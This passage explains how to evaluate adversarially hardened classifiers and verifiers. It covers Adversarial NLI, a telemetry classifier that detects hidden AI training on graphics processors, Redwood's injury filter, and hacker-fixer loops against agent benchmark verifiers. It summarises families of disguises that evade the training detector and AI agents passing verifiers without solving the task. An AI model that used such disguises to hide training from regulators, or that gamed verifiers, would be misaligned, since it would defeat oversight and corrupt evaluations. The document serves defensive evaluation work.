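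They also partly answer the charge of unfairness. For a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, they had writers attack two models of different designs together, so that the examples would depend less on the quirks of either. Phang and colleagues agree that combining models may reduce the bias, but not the surplus of disputed labels, which appeared whichever model did the filtering. The results from Phang and colleagues also give some support to Nie and colleagues, who meant Adversarial NLI to challenge future models as well. The examples were harder for every model, and stronger models still tended to do better.

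The fairness objection matters most when someone wants to rank models. It matters less to a developer looking for one classifier's weaknesses, who needs a test aimed at that classifier. For comparisons, Bowman and Dahl suggest regular competitions that measure how hard it is to collect valid adversarial examples against each of several systems. Each model then has its own attackers, so none benefits merely from making different mistakes.

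### Holding out a whole family of decoys

When developers split decoys at random into training and test sets, most test decoys closely resemble ones in the training set. A high score may then show only that the classifier has memorized the tricks used in training. Developers can make the test harder by reserving every decoy that uses one kind of trick for the test set.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that detects whether a graphics processor is training an AI model, which some proposals for regulating AI depend on knowing. The classifier uses only readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second, and has no access to the model or its data. Across about 1,400 runs on nine types of processor, it was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

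In five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training runs in new ways and then retrained the classifier on them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. For the held-out test, they trained the classifier without one family and measured how much of that family's disguised training it detected:

| Round | General approach | Detected before retraining | Detected after, family seen | Detected after, family held out |
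|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering how hard the processor works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other programs | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Blending training with ordinary model use | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one processor | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several processors | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Designing disguises with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

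In every round, the classifier scores 100% on families seen in training, so only the held-out scores can show whether it is robust or has memorised the disguises. The held-out average was 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2% over all 20.

The classifier detected only 42.6% of the hardest family when that family was held out. This figure is more relevant to a regulator than the average because an evader wouldn't choose a family at random.

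Held-out scores can still be too optimistic. The four families that spread training over several processors resemble one another, and when Rahman and Tajdari held out one of them, the other three could stay in the training data. They also added some of the classifier's measurements after studying a disguise that had worked, so the classifier's design still reflects what they learned from that disguise even when it is left out of the training data.

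Round 5 shows that testing on held-out families can miss large weaknesses. At the end of round 4, the classifier detected at least 98% of the examples in each of that round's families when that family was held out of training. Evaders who could then inspect the classifier reduced detection to 6% in the worst case. Retraining corrected the failures on those particular disguises, but nobody ran another round of informed attacks on the retrained classifier. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether someone with full knowledge of the classifier can always defeat it.

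### How long people need to find a failure

Developers can also measure how much work it takes to find each new failure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a paper on systems where a single failure could be catastrophic. The researchers used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and the classifier has to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt.

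They trained the first classifier on fan fiction and then improved it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier accepted as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

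The classifier blocked any continuation with an injury score above about 0.2%. This strict threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the language model could write another, and people rated the accepted continuations almost as highly as unfiltered ones.

On an ordinary test, the three rounds made no visible difference. The researchers collected 100,033 random continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The time contractors needed to find a failure did change (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

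| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Final classifier | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In the main comparison, contractors used the tool, and the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without revealing which one it was. Other people confirmed that each apparent failure contained an injury. This design avoids much of the unfairness of a shared adversarial test because the same group of people creates new attacks against each classifier.

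Time also measures effort that a fooling rate leaves out. Contractors could revise one story until it fooled the classifier, so the share of successful stories would depend on when they gave up. In the question-answering trial described earlier, the generated questions halved the error rate but nearly tripled the writing time per confirmed error.

Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is a modest gain for a system that should never fail. With the tool, a contractor would find about 18 failures in the final classifier in eight hours, compared with 37 in the first. The contractors had also attacked earlier versions in the same ways, so the classifier may have learned to recognise their habits, and a different group might have found failures faster.

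The average time also counts every failure equally, however severe. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. One of the worst failures they found in the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries. A developer who cares about blatant failures should measure the time it takes to find one of those.

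The new attacks that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on its predecessors, so most of its remaining failures predated retraining.

### Challengers from outside the loop

An adversarial loop repairs only the errors that its challenger finds. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a challenger's failure to find errors can be misleading. The paper studies verifiers, the programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a benchmark task. A decoy here is a submission that passes the verifier without solving the task. Three leading models found decoys for 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) without seeing the verifier's code.

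The loop has three roles, each filled by a language model or, in one of the experiments, partly by a stored solution:

1. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. If it fails three times, the loop stops.
2. A fixer changes the verifier to reject the successful attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new verifier rejects its solution, the loop discards the change.

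The hacker can work blind, knowing only the task, or with access to the verifier's code. Fixes can also be shared between tasks that use the same verifier. Zhong and colleagues compared these options on KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors. The hacker and fixer were Gemini 3 Flash, and the outside attackers were two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows how often their attacks passed, with and without hints about publicly known exploits:

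| Version of the loop | Gemini, with hints | Gemini, no hints | Claude, with hints | Claude, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind hacker, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind hacker, shared fixes | 6% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Hacker sees the code, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hacker sees the code, shared fixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the blind hacker ran out of successful attacks after two iterations, but half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with hints still passed, and Claude's success rates had not changed. Testing with the blind hacker alone would have wrongly suggested that the verifier was secure.

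In the last row, by contrast, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations, even though no outside attack had passed since iteration 8. Access to the code made the hacker much more thorough. On one task it found a type of exploit that had not appeared in any of 49 blind attempts.

The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because this part of the experiment is a fixed test. Zhong and colleagues generated the outside attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier, so the attackers had no chance to study the hardened version and look for a way around it.

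The raw loop also blocked honest solutions. On KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a stored reference solution that didn't use a standard method many honest submissions rely on. The fixer banned that method along with the exploits, and the final verifier rejected every honest solution from both models. The figures in the last row come from a version with the excessive rules relaxed, which accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's. A verifier that rejects everything blocks every attack, so developers should always also report the share of legitimate inputs it accepts.

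Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, where a language model did serve as the solver. Over 77 tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks made without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of the known exploits, which people had devised, required creative leaps that current agents miss. Some tasks can't be repaired this way. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result the verifier checks is the same if the agent only deletes the file.

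### What a low fooling rate supports

A low fooling rate is evidence that a classifier resists a particular challenger with particular access and a particular budget. The budget matters even if the challenger and its access stay the same. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. On Terminal Bench, 17% of attacks made without hints succeeded against the hardened verifiers, but three attempts per task defeated 30% of the tasks. Independent attempts would have defeated about 42%. The lower figure suggests that some tasks resisted repeated attacks while others remained easy to exploit, a difference hidden by the average over attempts.

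When a test is small, the true fooling rate may also be above zero even if no attack succeeds. None of Gemini's 49 unhinted attacks passed the final KernelBench verifier, but a true success rate of up to about 6% is consistent with that result. This range accounts only for chance variation among attacks of the same kind. More attempts by the same model would narrow it, but they wouldn't show how often a person who had read the verifier's code could fool it.
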